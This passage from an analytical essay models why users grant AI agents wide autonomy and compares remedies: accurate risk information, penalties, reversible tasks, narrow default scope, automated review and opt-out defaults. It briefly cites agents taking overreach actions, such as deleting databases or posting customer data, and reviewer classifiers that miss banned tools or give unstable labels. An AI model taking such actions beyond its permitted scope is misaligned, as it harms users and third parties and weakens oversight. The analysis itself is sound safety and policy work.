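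The model that combines estimation error with appetite illustrates how learning the true risk might change who grants wide autonomy. With 1,000 users, σ = τ = 1 and V* = −2, the expected loss is about 7.4 times the benefit, and about 79 users grant wide autonomy. If everyone learned the true risk, about 23 would. About 64 of the 79 would go back to the prompts, and about 8 people who had overestimated the risk would start granting autonomy.

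Suppose instead that the authorities raise everyone's bar by 1, for example through penalties that make each user feel the expected loss 2.7 times as heavily. That leaves 17, and nobody becomes bolder. Doing both leaves 1. Neither remedy alone gets close to that, because information doesn't deter people with an extreme appetite for risk, and a higher bar can't stop those who badly underestimate the risk. Someone who perceives a £100 expected loss as £10 will treat it as £27 after the change, which is still far too little.

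The best single remedy depends on the mixture, as the next table shows for the same 1,000 users.

| Variance of error | Variance of appetite | Grant autonomy now | After accurate information | After raising the bar by 1 | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.4 | 79 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 79 | 23 | 17 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 79 | 57 | 17 | 9 |

Raising the bar has the same effect in every row, so it may appeal to a regulator who doesn't know why people are bold. But it also discourages wide autonomy on tasks where that is a good idea. If V* is +1 and error and appetite vary equally, 760 of the 1,000 users initially grant autonomy. Accurate information raises that number to 841, while the higher bar lowers it to 500. A penalty that deters people from leaving an agent alone with a live database will also deter them from leaving one alone with a spare copy, unless whoever imposes it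 can tell the two apart.

### Remedies that need no diagnosis

Changing the task avoids the need to work out why somebody is bold. Suppose the client's web host kept deleted files for 30 days, so that a failure cost £100 of somebody's time instead of £2,000. The expected loss falls from £80 to £4. A, B and C can all leave the prompts off without changing their beliefs, conscience or attitude to risk, and this is now the right choice, worth £46 a night to developer and client together. Even D can do only £100 of damage, provided D can't also erase the copies.

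Bostrom and colleagues note that being able to undo an action reduces the unilateralist's curse but doesn't remove it. People waste effort reversing mistakes, the harm may occur before anyone notices, and two people who disagree can keep undoing each other's work. Some actions, such as sending an email or leaking a password, can't be undone. A short delay before the email is sent would let the user cancel it, but only if the user is watching.

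People may also respond to a safeguard by giving the agent more freedom. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 55.1% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission when safeguards constrained risky actions. This is reasonable if the safeguard covers the action. One interviewee relied on backups and Git (software that records every version of a project's files) to recover from mistakes. Git can restore deleted code, but it can't retract customer data that the agent has posted publicly.

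A narrow default scope limits how far a mistake can spread. The agent starts with access to one folder and has to ask for more. This protects everyone who never thinks about the setting, including people who would have misjudged it. It does least for the people most likely to need it, because those who widen the scope are likely to be the boldest users. Designers should also be wary of software that widens the scope automatically after a long run of approvals. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the user may only be tired.

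Automated review doesn't depend on the user's reasons either, but it does depend on what happens after the reviewing model flags an action. In Yan's experiment, the model flagged every overreach action, but users still approved nearly half of them. A reviewer that blocks actions outright avoids this weakness but makes its own mistakes. Yan also tested an AI classifier that sorts an agent's tools by what they can do. When a user had banned a category of action, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending doubtful cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%. When Yan repeatedly classified ten deliberately difficult tools from the set, the labels for half of them changed between runs, so users can't treat such a classifier as a firm boundary.

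### Whether to protect users from their own choices

All of these measures also restrict people who have made no mistake. Suppose a developer working on a personal project knows that the agent fails on 4% of nights, would bear the whole £2,000 loss and has C's attitude to risk. By the developer's own standards, wide autonomy is worth £10 a night. A rule that forces the prompts back on takes that away and benefits nobody else. Buchak argues that such attitudes can be rational, so we can't call the choice an error just because most people would choose differently. Opponents of the rule can fairly add that the remedy for misjudgement is to tell people the facts and then leave them alone.

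They can also question whether the people setting the rule would judge any better. Shavell's model assumes that a regulator who sets one standard for everybody can't see each user's circumstances. Armstrong argued that large technology companies should take the unilateralist's curse into account, because they can roll out an innovation to so many people at once, and shouldn't rely on their own initial judgement. This applies to defaults that are too strict as well as those that are too loose.

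Defenders of limits reply that few bold users resemble that well-informed developer. In the model where error and appetite vary equally, 79 of 1,000 users grant autonomy, and 64 of them would stop if they knew the true risk. A limit gives those 64 what they would have chosen with better information. It also overrides the other 15, who would still grant autonomy, and 8 more users who would grant it if they knew the true risk. But if appetite has four times the variance of error, 57 people would choose wide autonomy even with full information, and the case for overriding them is much weaker. The dispute therefore depends partly on how much appetite varies relative to error, which nobody has measured. Defenders can add that people may misjudge their own appetite for risk until real money is at stake.

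The defenders also think the user is rarely the only person at risk. A personal laptop usually holds other people's messages and addresses, and an attacker who hijacks an agent can use it against strangers. The defenders are mostly right about agents connected to email or the internet, but wrong about an agent in a sealed container, where the worst outcome is that the user loses a weekend's work.

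A default that users can switch off is a reasonable compromise when the loss would be their own. Before a user switched it off, the software would show the measured failure rate for that kind of task and ask how large a loss the user could accept. This would take an informed risk-taker about a minute. Someone like A would leave the default on, but only after reading the message, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command that was displayed on their screen. Making the exemption expire after a month would at least prevent one careless click from having an effect for years.

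A user's willingness to take risks does not justify exposing somebody else to a loss, but that person's consent would. Suppose B explained the risk to the client and offered a discount. At a 4% failure rate, the client loses £60 a night on average and would want a discount of at least that much. B gains only £30 after B's own share of the loss, so if both are neutral about risk, no discount would leave them both better off. At 2%, the client loses £30 and B gains £40, so a discount of £35 would benefit both.
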